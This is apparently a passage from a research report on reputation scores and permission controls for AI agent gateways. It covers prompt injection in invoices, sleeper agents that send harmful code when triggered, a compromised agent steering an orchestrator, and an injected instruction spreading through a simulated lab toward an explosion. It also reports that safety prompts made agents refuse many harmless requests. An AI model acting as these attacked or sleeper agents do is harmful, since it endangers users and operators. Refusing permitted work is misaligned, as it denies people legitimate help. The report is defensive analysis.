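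*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool its own threshold, though it scores agents instead of outside callers. To use a tool, an agent needs a high enough score both overall and on the qualities the tool depends on, such as accuracy. Its permission is a short-lived token, and the system decides at every step whether to renew it.

Their mathematics also shows how a threshold can shut out a reliable agent permanently. If an agent passes a share ρ of its checks and each failure counts ω times as much as a success, its score for that quality settles at:

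ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ))

When ω is 3, the score of an agent that passes 90 per cent of its checks settles at 0.75, so the gateway would almost never let it use a tool that requires a score of 0.8.

A single cut-off is easier to test than graded restriction, and easier to explain to a supplier who complains. With graded restriction, a fast attack can also finish while the caller is still in a middle band. If the caller is a compromised agent, its messages to other agents should be among the first things the gateway blocks, even if the agent keeps most of its other tools.

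Bands may also cause a caller with a score near a boundary to lose and regain a tool several times in one day. The company could prevent this by removing the tool when the score falls to 0.7 and restoring it only when the score reaches 0.75. The supplier would then wait about fifteen hours to upload invoices again, instead of nine.

### Delegation tokens

A delegation token limits what an agent may do for another agent during one task. In the version Chen and colleagues propose, the gateway issues a token that lists the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and the task. The agent that receives the task can use only tools that appear both in the token and in its own policy:

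permitted tools = tools in the token ∩ tools in the agent's own policy

If that agent passes on part of the task, the next token can keep or remove permissions but never add any.

For example, an employee asks the research agent how much the company owes a supplier. The research agent passes the question to the finance agent with a fifteen-minute token for invoice look-ups. The finance agent's own policy allows look-ups and payments, but the token limits it to look-ups for this task. If a prompt injection in an invoice leads the model to propose a payment, the gateway refuses it.

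The gateway would refuse the payment even if the employee and both agents had perfect reputations, because the token depends on the task and not on anyone's record. A gateway can combine the token and the score by allowing only tools that the caller's role, the delegation token and the score band all permit. The role and the token then still limit a caller whose score is wrongly high, but the token cannot restore the tools an innocent caller loses when its score is wrongly low.

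A delegation token also can't prevent misuse of the permissions it grants. If the finance agent may send emails as part of the task, an injection could make it send the invoices to an attacker, so the token would also need to limit the recipients. Chen and colleagues point to the Agent Authorization Profile, a proposed extension of the OAuth standard for delegated access, which can limit the domains, rate and hours for each tool.

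Narrow tokens can also block legitimate work. Suppose the finance agent asks the mail agent to send the answer to the employee. The first token covered only invoice look-ups, and the mail agent's own policy doesn't include those, so the mail agent has no permitted tools. Someone has to foresee the need for an email or approve the email when the need arises.

LiteLLM already combines permissions in a similar way. When an administrator ties a key to an agent, the gateway allows only tool servers on both the key's list and the agent's, according to LiteLLM's *MCP Permission Management*. These lists don't change with the task, so the finance agent would keep its payment tool while it answered a question about invoices. LiteLLM also treats a missing list as no restriction, so every tool server is open if nobody has written any lists.

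### Restrictions already in use

Many gateway controls in use are based on fixed roles. In LiteLLM, administrators list the tools that each key, team, user or agent may use, and the lists don't change with the caller's conduct. LiteLLM's *Agent Permission Management* describes a similar control over which agents a key can call. LiteLLM also supports spending limits for each key, according to Chen and colleagues. API7's *Control Tool Access* describes a second gateway that also uses lists of tools for each key. In that gateway, a ban on a tool overrides any permission to use it. A reputation system could use these controls by changing the lists when a caller's score falls.

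OpenAI restricts accounts based on their behaviour. According to its help page on additional safety checks, OpenAI can temporarily add checks to an account when many of its recent requests are flagged as risky in cybersecurity or biology. The checks apply to every request the account sends to two GPT-5.6 models, including harmless ones, and new flagged activity extends them. The user can wait or choose a faster, less capable model, and OpenAI doesn't switch models without telling the user.

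These account checks resemble the fleet-wide proposal because activity in Codex can affect the same user's requests in ChatGPT, and the effect fades with time. But they screen for dangerous requests to a model, not attempts to compromise agents. OpenAI had earlier planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests, which work without a reputation, but by GPT-5.6 it was using both.

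OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for cybersecurity professionals, grants access by fixed roles. It has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Approval for Blue covers a particular person or service, project and model, and Red requires separate approval, as OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains. Individuals also need a paid plan, stronger account security and a hardware security key, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. The programme lets honest specialists avoid some restrictions, but a casual user might not want to meet its requirements.

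| System | What triggers or sets the restriction | What changes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Administrators' lists | Tools | Fixed role |
| API7 | Administrators' lists | Tools | Fixed role |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Suspicious cyber activity | Less capable model | Behaviour |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Recent flagged requests | Slower checks on every request | Behaviour |
| OpenAI, cyber models in the API | Suspicious activity above a threshold | Temporary loss of access | Behaviour |
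| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Approval of a person or organisation | Wider access for cyber work | Fixed role |

The API rules matter to the example company because its gateway is itself a caller of OpenAI's API. If the gateway sends everyone's requests through one account without identifying the user behind each request, a single malicious caller could cause all 10,000 callers to lose access to the cyber models. OpenAI describes a seven-day suspension, with appeals. If the gateway attaches a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI can suspend only the user responsible, after a human review and warnings. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a gateway feature that passes these identifiers on.

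OpenAI treats risky biology and chemistry requests more severely. Its *Safety checks* describes graded steps that begin with delayed answers, but a high-confidence violation leads to a complete block on the user's identifier. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock individual identifiers, so one blocked by mistake stays blocked.

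## How well do trust scores contain attacks in tests?

Nobody appears to have published a test of fleet-wide caller reputation, which Chen and colleagues only proposed. The closest evidence comes from systems that score the agents inside a team. In the best of these tests, a defence with a trust score blocked about nine in ten attacks, and the agents completed nearly as many tasks as without it. The other tests are simulations or use measures that don't show how many attacks succeeded.

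Some of this evidence also applies to scoring callers. A gateway that scores callers must also combine weak signs of abuse over time, with the same tradeoff between acting early and not restricting innocent callers. The results apply most directly to the example company's own six agents, which are callers whenever they send each other requests.

These test results apply less well to the 10,000 outside callers. A coding team has a few agents with known roles, and its defence can read everything they send each other. The gateway has much less information about a customer who sends two requests a month. A system can also replace a compromised agent with a clean copy, which a company can't do with a customer.

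Four studies tested a trust score for agents:

| Study | Agents | Attack | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Coding teams in four frameworks | Agents that turn malicious later | Attacks blocked, tasks completed, false positives |
| Quadri | Simulated fleet of four | A compromised agent that works through its orchestrator | Points the orchestrator lost |
| Jamshidi | 20 | Harmful queries of five kinds | Accuracy and an index of risk |
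| Nipu and colleagues | One, with no language model | An agent that stays cooperative but becomes unreliable | Steps until it lost a permission |

### Agents that turn malicious later

Li and colleagues developed DynaTrust, which combines a screening model, a jury of agents and trust scores. They tested it in four frameworks for teams of agents, with five language models in each. The teams wrote code for HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises. Some of the coding agents were sleeper agents. When a trigger appeared, they sent their teammates harmful instructions or code modelled on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The tests included five ordinary tasks for every trigger.

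One of the comparisons was a strict "zero-trust" version that isolated an agent after a single failed check:

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Tasks completed | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Zero-trust | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

AgentShield, an existing defence that judges each message without regard to the sender's past, blocked 48.7 per cent of attacks.

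These figures leave out the roughly 7 per cent of attacks that the language models refused on their own. The 92.4 per cent must refer to the remaining attacks, because in some combinations the two percentages add up to more than 100. On that reading, about 93 per cent of all attacks succeeded with no defence and about 7 per cent with DynaTrust.

The comparison with zero-trust is the best argument for a graded score. Zero-trust, which isolates agents immediately, stopped slightly more attacks than DynaTrust, but its teams completed 18 percentage points fewer tasks because language models often make innocent mistakes. DynaTrust could let one mistake pass and still act on a series of them.

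### What the record of past behaviour adds

Li and colleagues also ran DynaTrust with parts switched off, which shows how much the trust record contributes. These are the averages over their 20 combinations:

| Parts in use | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Screening model only | 7% | 1.3% |
| Jury only | 41% | 15% |
| Everything except the trust record | 80% | 6.6% |
| Everything | 92% | 2.4% |

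The system already blocked 80 per cent of attacks without a trust record. Adding one raised that to 92 per cent and cut false positives by almost two thirds. No other test gives such direct evidence that a record of past conduct is worth keeping.

The rise from 41 to 80 per cent is odd. The screening model only selects which messages the jury considers, so adding it shouldn't make the jury catch more. Isolation may explain the difference, since an isolated agent can't attack again, but the published results don't measure this effect separately.

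The results may also overstate how well the method works. Li and colleagues chose its settings by searching many combinations for the best, and they don't describe keeping back a separate set of attacks for the final test.

### How long isolation takes

In a longer run of 100 turns, Li and colleagues followed one sleeper agent that attacked 20 times and otherwise behaved normally. Its trust fell sharply after each early attack and partly recovered in between. The system isolated it only at turn 69, when its trust fell to 0.226, and replaced it with a copy that had no memory of the earlier conversation. The copy's trust reached about 0.95 within three turns.

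This is slow for containing an attack that spreads. If the attacks came at an even pace, the agent made about 14 before it was isolated. Even if the other checks blocked four in five, about three would have reached other agents. The attack could keep growing if more than about a third of those messages compromised the agents that read them.

The run therefore suggests that stopping an attack depends mainly on the checks on individual messages, while the score removes agents that keep attacking. A gateway with a caller score but weak checks on each request would have little protection during those first 69 turns.

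Replacing an agent with a clean one is useful for a fleet's own agents. If the company's mail agent fell below the threshold, the company could keep the service running by starting a new one without the attacker's instructions in its memory.

### Blaming the orchestrator

KYA comes closest to the vLLM proposal because it scores people and automated services as well as agents, but its attack tests scored only agents. In the main test, Quadri simulated a bank's loan office with an orchestrator and three other agents, which checked documents, screened applicants against sanctions lists and reviewed credit risk. An attacker had compromised the document checker and was influencing the orchestrator through it. The orchestrator caused no security events itself, so a system that scored each agent only on its own conduct would have missed the attacker's influence on it.

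KYA also counts misconduct by an agent against the orchestrator that delegated to it. The orchestrator entered the "risky" range on the fourth attempt to use an unapproved tool and the "blocked" range on the twelfth. For data leaks, it entered those ranges on the second and fourth leaks.

These results follow from KYA's fixed deductions: 50 − 4 × 3 is 38, below the threshold of 40, and 50 − 12 × 3 is 14, below the threshold of 15. The simulation confirms that the software lowers the right trust score, but not that this contains the attack. Four data leaks would already be a serious incident for a bank. Quadri cites a success rate of 40 to 78 per cent for this kind of attack on undefended systems, but gives no rate for systems that use KYA.

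The orchestrator kept its good score in a control run where all the agents it used were clean, but a single run can't establish a false-positive rate. If a gateway acted on the score, a fault in one helper would also cause it to stop the orchestrator, which coordinates the whole office.

Quadri also tested KYA on 1,200 attacks from PyRIT and Garak, two toolkits for testing the security of language models. KYA blocked or flagged 1,068 of them, or 89 per cent. A flag records the event but lets the action go ahead, so KYA may have prevented a much smaller share. As Quadri points out, the 89 per cent measures only how well KYA detects hostile inputs, not what the trust score contributes. The test included no harmless requests, so it doesn't measure how often the same checks would flag them.

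Most of the attacks KYA missed were prompt injections spread over several turns. A record that combines weak signs over time should help most with these, but it can't help if no turn produces an event.

The test does show that the bookkeeping is fast enough. Recording an event took a median of 7.3 milliseconds with PostgreSQL, a common database, and 20 parallel processes together completed about 1,800 operations a second. At those speeds, the example company could keep a score for each of its 10,000 callers without slowing them noticeably.

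### Choosing which agents answer

SGTO-MAS, Jamshidi's system for choosing which agents work on a query, favours agents with high trust and low estimated risk. In the test, it chose from 20 agents, running on four language models, to answer 500 queries, half of them adversarial. The attacks included prompt injections and attempts to misuse tools or extract data.

| Method | Accuracy | Risk index | Time per query |
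|---|---|---|---|
| SGTO-MAS, about four agents | 0.842 | 0.301 | 24 seconds |
| All 20 agents | 0.840 | 0.389 | 36 seconds |
| Random choice of agents | 0.745 | 0.498 | 23 seconds |

SGTO-MAS was as accurate as the full pool of agents and took two thirds as long. Its lower risk index is harder to interpret, because the system computes the index from the threat category assigned to each query and estimates of each agent's weaknesses, not from the share of attacks that succeeded. The system also picks agents partly to make the index low, so a lower index shows that the selection procedure worked as designed, but the agents may have obeyed just as many injections.

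The trust scores also barely changed during the test. Their average was 0.406 and their minimum 0.400, so trust was below 0.5 in at least 94 per cent of runs. When Jamshidi removed the trust model, the risk index rose from 0.30 to 0.34. Removing the risk estimates raised it to 0.42, so they lowered the index more than the trust model did.

SGTO-MAS offers only a limited lesson about restricting callers, because it scores the agents that answer and keeps no record of who asks. A malicious caller could send a hundred harmful queries and keep the same access. Involving fewer agents in each request could still reduce the number an attack reaches, and a company can do that without a reputation system.

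### Permissions that follow the weakest score

Nipu and colleagues' Trust-Gated Capability Control has the most detailed rule for turning trust into permissions. It keeps five scores for each agent: factual reliability, cooperative behaviour, adherence to its role, social accountability and compliance with the institution's rules. A low score on one quality also lowers the effective scores for qualities that depend on it. For example, if cooperative behaviour depends fully on factual reliability, an agent that scores 0.8 for behaviour and 0.3 for reliability has an effective behaviour score of 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24.

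The system then combines the five effective scores into a result close to the lowest, and compares the five scores with each tool's thresholds. An agent therefore can't make up for false statements by being agreeable, as it could if the system used a single average.

The test simulated one agent, using random draws to decide whether it passed each check. For 80 steps, the agent passed about 90 per cent of checks of every kind. It then began to fail 70 per cent of the checks on factual reliability while still behaving cooperatively. Over 400 runs, the system withdrew a high-risk permission after 3.1 steps on average. A rule based only on cooperative behaviour would never have withdrawn it.

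The simulation assumes a working check for factual reliability, which is the hard part to build in practice. An attacker whose agent passed the check would keep the permission.

Withdrawing permission this quickly may also harm honest agents. With the simulation's settings, the score for factual reliability starts near 0.75. It would normally still be about 0.7 after three steps and take at least ten to fall to 0.55, the threshold for the combined score. The combined score was therefore probably close to the threshold before the attack began, and an honest agent could have lost its permission after a few unlucky checks. Nipu and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate or the effect on completed tasks.

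They also report that, across 20,000 random sets of scores, the combined score always stayed within the limits they had proved. This is a useful check on the algebra, but it doesn't test whether the scores describe real agents correctly.

### The danger of a high score

A score can also do harm by making a system trust somebody too much. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 1,488 conversations between two agents, where one held sensitive information and the other asked for help with a task. In one scenario, a project manager's agent needs the total cost of a team's salaries, and the agent with the records may answer with everyone's name and pay.

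The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second to low, medium or high, and measured how often it disclosed more than the task required. With the framework AgentScope, the rates were:

| Model | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Part of this increase comes from the experiment's design, because the trust setting also loosened the check on what the agent could disclose and let it give more detail. The conversations also work out to only four or five for each combination of scenario, trust level, model and framework.

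Xu and colleagues say that higher trust also made the agents more successful at their tasks, which would make this a paradox. But the success rates they give for Llama-3-8B (0.05, 0.22 and 0.71) are identical to its rates of excessive disclosure, and the chart they cite plots disclosure. The experiment therefore gives good reason to worry about high trust but little evidence that it helps agents do their tasks.

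These results matter for Chen and colleagues' idea that callers should earn wider access through safe use. A gateway that relaxed its checks for callers with high scores would deliberately do what the trust setting did in these tests. The results aren't evidence against removing permissions from callers with low scores.

Most of the conversations had no attacker. Agents disclosed too much in 41 per cent of urgent or out-of-scope requests, compared with 20 per cent of impersonation attempts. Obvious signs of an attack seem to have put the agents on guard, but urgent requests from colleagues did not. A reputation system would have trouble with such requests too, since the colleague may have a perfect record.

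### Attackers and callers in the tests

None of the four tests of trust scores included an attacker that learned how the full score worked and adapted to it. Li and colleagues' sleeper agents came closest because they mixed attacks with normal work, but they attacked whenever a trigger appeared, regardless of their current trust. *Mind Viruses* did test its written warning against attacks evolved to get past it. Without a similar test, a trust score's success rate is weak evidence of how well it would contain a determined attacker.

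The tests also contained a much higher proportion of attacks than ordinary traffic does. Half of Jamshidi's queries and about one in six of the DynaTrust test's samples were adversarial, while one in a thousand of the example company's callers is malicious. None of these studies followed real customers over weeks, who forget passwords, run badly written software and change staff. The false-positive rate of 2.2 per cent for harmless coding tasks can't be assumed to apply to them.

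### What a score could add to other defences

Several defences reduce harm without keeping any record of conduct. Xu and colleagues tried two. They divided sensitive information among several agents, so that no single one could reveal all of it, or they added a guardian agent that checked answers before they went out:

| Model and trust level | No defence | Divided information | Guardian agent |
|---|---|---|---|
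| DeepSeek, low | 12% | 21% | 10% |
| DeepSeek, high | 50% | 39% | 40% |
| Llama-3-8B, low | 5% | 15% | 9% |
| Llama-3-8B, high | 71% | 38% | 36% |

Both defences helped when trust was high, but dividing the information made the exposure rate worse when trust was low. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the extra messages between agents, which their measure counted as slight exposure even though they contained no personal data.

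Other fixed defences did better against spreading attacks. The sandbox in *AgentWorm* and the warning paragraph in *Mind Viruses* stopped the attacks they were tested against, and a cap on actions ended the one in Microsoft's test. All three work against a caller's first attack, when there is no history on which to base a reputation score. Operators should therefore set up such defences before adding a score.

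A score becomes useful when the same caller can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, and the gateway records every failure as a refused tool call. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is then:

| Defence | Up to 6 attempts | Up to 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Existing checks only | 26% | 92% |
| Better checks, which halve the success rate | 14% | 72% |
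| Existing checks, caller blocked after two refusals | 10% | 10% |
| Better checks, caller blocked after two refusals | 5% | 5% |

Better checks help against any caller, but a patient attacker can still get past them by trying repeatedly. If agents share a record and block a caller after two refusals, he gets only two attempts, even if he divides them among six agents. He would get twelve attempts and a 46 per cent chance of success if each of the six kept its own count.

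The advantage depends on how well the log records failures. If the gateway recorded only half of them, the 10 per cent would rise to about 18 per cent, even with no limit on the number of attempts. If the attempts came from poisoned documents that different employees opened, the failures would be split among the employees' records, and there might never be two in the same record. The rule would also block innocent callers who made two mistakes, so an operator would have to weigh the attacks it prevents against the ordinary work it interrupts.

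## How often would innocent callers be restricted?

Most callers restricted by a reputation system would probably be innocent, because innocent callers vastly outnumber attackers. Nobody appears to have measured how often a fleet-wide score would restrict innocent callers, so any estimate has to rest on arithmetic and on evidence from similar systems, such as limits on internet addresses and OpenAI's checks on accounts.

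### Why rare attackers lead to poor precision

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used a medical test to explain the problem. The test is correct for 99 per cent of sick people and 99 per cent of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, the test identifies 99 of the 100 who are sick, but also gives a positive result for about 10,000 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1 per cent chance of being sick. People who overlook how rare the disease is commit the base-rate fallacy.

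The same arithmetic applies to the example company, which has 10,000 callers, ten of them malicious. Suppose its score catches 90 per cent of the malicious callers and has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent among the innocent ones. The gateway restricts nine attackers and about 100 innocent callers, so its precision is about 8 per cent. To restrict equal numbers of each, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09 per cent:

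| False-positive rate for callers | Attackers restricted | Innocent callers restricted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 0.09% | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

Even if the score caught all ten attackers, precision at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would rise only from 8 to 9 per cent.

Axelsson found the same pattern in systems that search computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site that produces a million log entries a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which affects ten entries. If the detector catches every break-in and wrongly flags one harmless entry in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real. With a detection rate of 70 per cent, the share falls only to 58 per cent. But if the detector wrongly flags one harmless entry in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of its alarms are real, even with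 perfect detection.

A false alarm at that site wastes a security officer's time. In the vLLM proposal, the gateway acts on the score automatically, so a false alarm mostly harms the innocent caller.

The company's precision also depends on the number of malicious callers, which a real company wouldn't know. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, precision would be 48 per cent with 100 malicious callers but under 1 per cent with one.

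False positives are easier to count when attackers are rare. The company could score callers for a month without acting on the scores and count how many fell below the threshold. If that number is large, nearly all of those callers must be innocent. Showing that the false positive rate is low enough takes a large test, though. To be 95 per cent confident that it is below 0.09 per cent, the company would need to score about 3,300 innocent callers without any falling below the threshold.

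### How errors on requests add up

Many detectors classify one request at a time, so a caller who makes more requests is more likely to be wrongly flagged at least once. Suppose a supplier's software sends 1,000 requests a day, and the detector wrongly flags each one with a probability of 0.1 per cent. The chance of no false flags that day is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or 37 per cent. The supplier therefore has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false flag, and about an 8 per cent chance of three or more.

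| Requests a day | At least one false flag | Three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | About 1 in 8 million |
| 100 | 10% | 0.015% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 99.7% |

If the company restricted everyone with three events in a day, it would restrict about 8 per cent of innocent callers who send 1,000 requests a day. Over 30 days, it would restrict 92 per cent of them at least once. A customer who sent ten requests a day would almost never reach three events. A low error rate per request can therefore still be far too high for busy callers.

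### Errors that repeat

These figures assume that each error is independent of the others. In practice, errors often repeat because callers repeat their work. If a nightly script sends the support agent a security log containing text that looks like an attack, the detector will probably flag the script every night.

Vaughan (2026), who blogs about OpenAI's coding tool Codex, reports that false positives from its cyber-risk classifier cluster in particular areas of software development. Chen and colleagues expect a similar problem with their score for multi-turn attacks, which could flag legitimate conversations that touch on sensitive topics.

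Clustering changes who suffers. Suppose every innocent caller sends 1,000 requests a day, and the detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of all requests. The number of callers with three or more false flags depends on how the flags are distributed:

| Distribution of false flags | Innocent callers restricted on a given day | Restricted at least once in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all callers | 8% | 92% |
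| All on 5% of callers, for 2% of their requests | 5% | 5% |
| All on 0.1% of callers, for every request | 0.1% | 0.1% |

When errors are clustered, the company restricts fewer innocent callers, but it restricts the same ones every day. Waiting won't help them, because their ordinary work causes the events. An operator therefore can't tell from an average error rate how many people a score will harm, or for how long, and would need to know the rate for each kind of work.

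### Scoring by rate instead of count

Dividing events by requests protects busy callers. If one in every 1,000 of a supplier's requests is falsely flagged, its rate stays at about 0.1 per cent however many days it keeps working.

Restricting callers by rate alone is unfair to those who send few requests, because one false flag in ten requests is a rate of 10 per cent. The company could require both three events and a rate of at least 1 per cent before it restricted anyone. It would then restrict the customer with ten requests only after three false flags, and the supplier with 1,000 requests only after ten in one day, which would happen by chance less than once in a million days.

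This rule doesn't help callers whose errors repeat. If 2 per cent of a supplier's requests trigger the detector, the rate stays at 2 per cent however many requests the supplier sends. Counting identical requests only once would help if a script resends the same text, but not if the text changes with each invoice. It would also count an attacker's repeated injection only once, even though retries sometimes work.

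The company could also compare each caller's rate with that caller's past rate. The nightly script's rate would be high but steady, while a stolen token's rate would probably rise suddenly. This comparison would miss a caller who had been malicious from the start, since that caller's rate would be steady too.

### How long the gateway should remember

A score with a long memory separates patient attackers from unlucky callers better, but it also takes longer to forgive mistakes. Suppose each event adds 1 to a decaying sum. An innocent caller gets one false flag a day on average, and a patient attacker causes four events a day:

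| Half-life | Innocent caller's average score | Attacker's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 1 day | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| 1 week | 10 | 40 |

With a half-life of one hour, both scores are near zero most of the time, so the gateway can't use them to distinguish the two callers. With a half-life of one week, a threshold of 20 separates the callers well, and their scores will rarely cross it by chance.

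Suppose a faulty software update causes 40 more false flags for the innocent caller in one morning, and the caller fixes it the same day. With the one-week half-life, the caller's score jumps from 10 to 50 and takes two weeks to fall back to 20. With a half-life of one day and a threshold of 3, the caller would regain access in just under five days. But with those settings, chance variation in false flags would push innocent callers over the threshold more often, and the attacker's score would sometimes drop below it.

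### Error rates of detectors

The conversation detector that Chen and colleagues cite has a detection rate of 90.8 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1.2 per cent, which gives a rough idea of the error rates a gateway might start with. If each of the company's 10,000 callers had one conversation, this detector would flag nine attackers and about 120 innocent callers, so 7 per cent of the flagged callers would be attackers. An innocent caller who had one conversation a day would have a 30 per cent chance of at least one false flag in 30 days, assuming independent errors. A flag need not lead to a restriction, because a reputation score could ignore a single one.

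The test covered attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules over several turns, and DynaTrust's rate of 2.2 per cent came from coding tasks. A filter that looks for prompt injections in invoices, emails and web pages could have a higher or lower error rate. The company would have to measure that rate on its own documents, because a security firm's ordinary emails, for example, will resemble attacks much more than a bakery's do.

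### Shared internet addresses

Websites have long blocked or slowed traffic from internet addresses with suspicious records. This can harm innocent people because many internet providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single address, so a website that blocks one abusive customer's address also blocks everyone else who shares it. Providers share addresses this way, through carrier-grade network address translation, because older-style addresses have run short.

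Giotsas and Fayed (2025), in *One IP address, many users*, studied the effect at Cloudflare, a company that protects websites. They trained a classifier to recognise shared addresses by the variety and volume of their traffic, and it was right 98 per cent of the time on test data. Cloudflare's customers limited the request rate of shared addresses three times as often as that of other addresses, even though bots sent a smaller share of the traffic from shared addresses (7 per cent on average, compared with 13.1 per cent for other addresses).

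The medians were almost equal, at 4.8 and 4.7 per cent. The averages differed because bots produced nearly all the traffic from some unshared addresses, while most shared addresses carried mainly human traffic, with some from bots.

Giotsas and Fayed don't report how many of the limited requests were harmless, so the threefold difference isn't a false-positive rate. Much of the difference may come from volume, because an address used by a thousand people sends more requests than one used by a single household and so reaches a fixed request limit more often. Cloudflare's own bot detection, which scores each request separately, didn't show the same bias. This supports scoring callers by rate instead of count.

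A shared bearer token would create the same problem for the example company. Suppose a supplier lets 200 employees use one token, and one person in 1,000 is malicious. There is an 18 per cent chance that at least one of the 200 is malicious, and restricting the token would then restrict all of them. Even if nobody is malicious, five requests a day from each employee add up to the 1,000 requests in the earlier calculation, so the token has the same 8 per cent chance of three false flags.

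The company can remedy this by giving each employee a separate token or by using on-behalf-of tokens. A website has no remedy as good, because people who share an internet address usually don't know it and can't change it. Giotsas and Fayed point out that the burden falls most heavily on developing regions, particularly parts of Africa and Asia, where providers have fewer addresses for each user.

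Address blocks can also affect innocent websites. Cloudflare describes an Austrian court order to block 11 of its addresses because of 14 sites accused of copyright violations. For two days, people in Austria couldn't reach thousands of other sites that used the same addresses. The order wasn't based on reputation scores, but it shows how much damage a restriction can do when others share the offender's identifier.

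### Users whom OpenAI rerouted

OpenAI's rerouting of suspicious Codex users is closer to restricting callers by reputation, because it depends on what each user does. Vaughan writes in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) that the classifier first reroutes single requests, but that repeated flags, even mistaken ones, can lead OpenAI to reroute everything the account sends. The user then has to wait or apply for Trusted Access.

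OpenAI says its monitors may flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, but expects them to affect only a very small portion of traffic. Even so, most of the flagged users could be innocent. For example, if the monitors flagged ten users in every 10,000 and only one in every 10,000 was malicious, at least nine in ten flagged users would be innocent.

Vaughan found dozens of reports of false positives in Codex's public code repository. These show that the problem is real but aren't enough to calculate a rate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many users it rerouted, and only some of those affected will have complained.

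Some users may not have known they were being rerouted. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a subscriber wrote that Codex became slower one afternoon in February and seemed to behave differently. The subscriber turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. Around that time, OpenAI was still planning to add rerouting notices to all versions of Codex, according to a statement that a user quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. If callers don't know about a restriction, they can't report it as a mistake, and the operator will underestimate its false-positive rate.

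A commenter on a Hacker News thread posted by usefulposter blamed a bug that had wrongly flagged some users, and thought OpenAI had since fixed it. That explanation is unconfirmed, but software faults are another reason errors aren't independent. A faulty detector update could restrict many innocent callers at once, including some who had never caused an event before.

The vLLM score would have more kinds of evidence to work with than OpenAI's cyber classifier, but also more ways to be wrong.

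### The agent that arXiv stopped

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, gives a small example of an innocent agent running into such a barrier. While learning from Doug how to download research papers, Mira tried to fetch one from arXiv, a public archive. Instead of the paper, Mira received a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. Mira said this was because arXiv blocks addresses in data centres, where cloud companies run their computers.

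That explanation may be wrong. Doug ran on the same cloud service and had downloaded the same paper earlier that day without a CAPTCHA. Doug suggested that this might be luck, or that arXiv hadn't yet flagged Doug's machine. Doug also gave Mira a link to a different arXiv address, and the download worked.

If Mira was right, arXiv judged it by the behaviour of other callers, as websites do with shared internet addresses. Mira had done nothing wrong and had no record with arXiv. But a CAPTCHA is meant to stop programs, and Mira is one, so arXiv correctly detected automation even though the download was harmless. The company's gateway would need to distinguish automated callers from harmful ones, because many of its legitimate callers are suppliers' software.

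### Defences that make agents less cooperative

Innocent callers can also lose service when a defence makes the agents themselves more suspicious. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured both this loss and the protection each defence gave.

The researchers simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. After the agents had begun their normal research, the researchers gave one of them an instruction intended to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion. The instruction then spread to other agents. The researchers tested five OpenAI models. For each combination of model and defence, they ran 12 versions of the attack three times each, for a total of 36 runs.

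Two of the defences were safety instructions in the system prompt. The passive one told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active one also told them to work against the spread of malicious instructions. The other two were "vaccines", false memories in which the agent had already received a malicious request and handled it safely. In the passive vaccine the agent refused the request, and in the active one it also warned the other agents.

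A separate experiment measured cooperation. The researchers took 30 agents with realistic message histories and gave each one six harmless but unusual instructions. GPT-4o judged whether the agents followed them. The averages over the five models were:

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless unusual instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
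| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety instructions prevented some explosions but made the agents refuse many more harmless requests. At these rates, if a fleet received ten unusual but harmless requests for every attack, the passive instruction would cause about 33 extra refusals for each extra attack it stopped.

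The effect on harmless instructions varied widely between models. With either safety instruction, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o avoided the explosion in all 36 runs, compared with 81 per cent of runs without a defence. But it followed only 26 per cent of the harmless instructions with the passive version and 17 per cent with the active one, down from 92 per cent. With the safety instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo avoided the explosion less often and also followed fewer harmless instructions.

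The vaccines seem to have avoided the tradeoff. They left cooperation almost unchanged, and the active vaccine gave the best average protection, though its lead over the safety instructions is within the margin of error. The passive vaccine didn't help the weakest model, GPT-4o mini, which still caused an explosion in half its runs.

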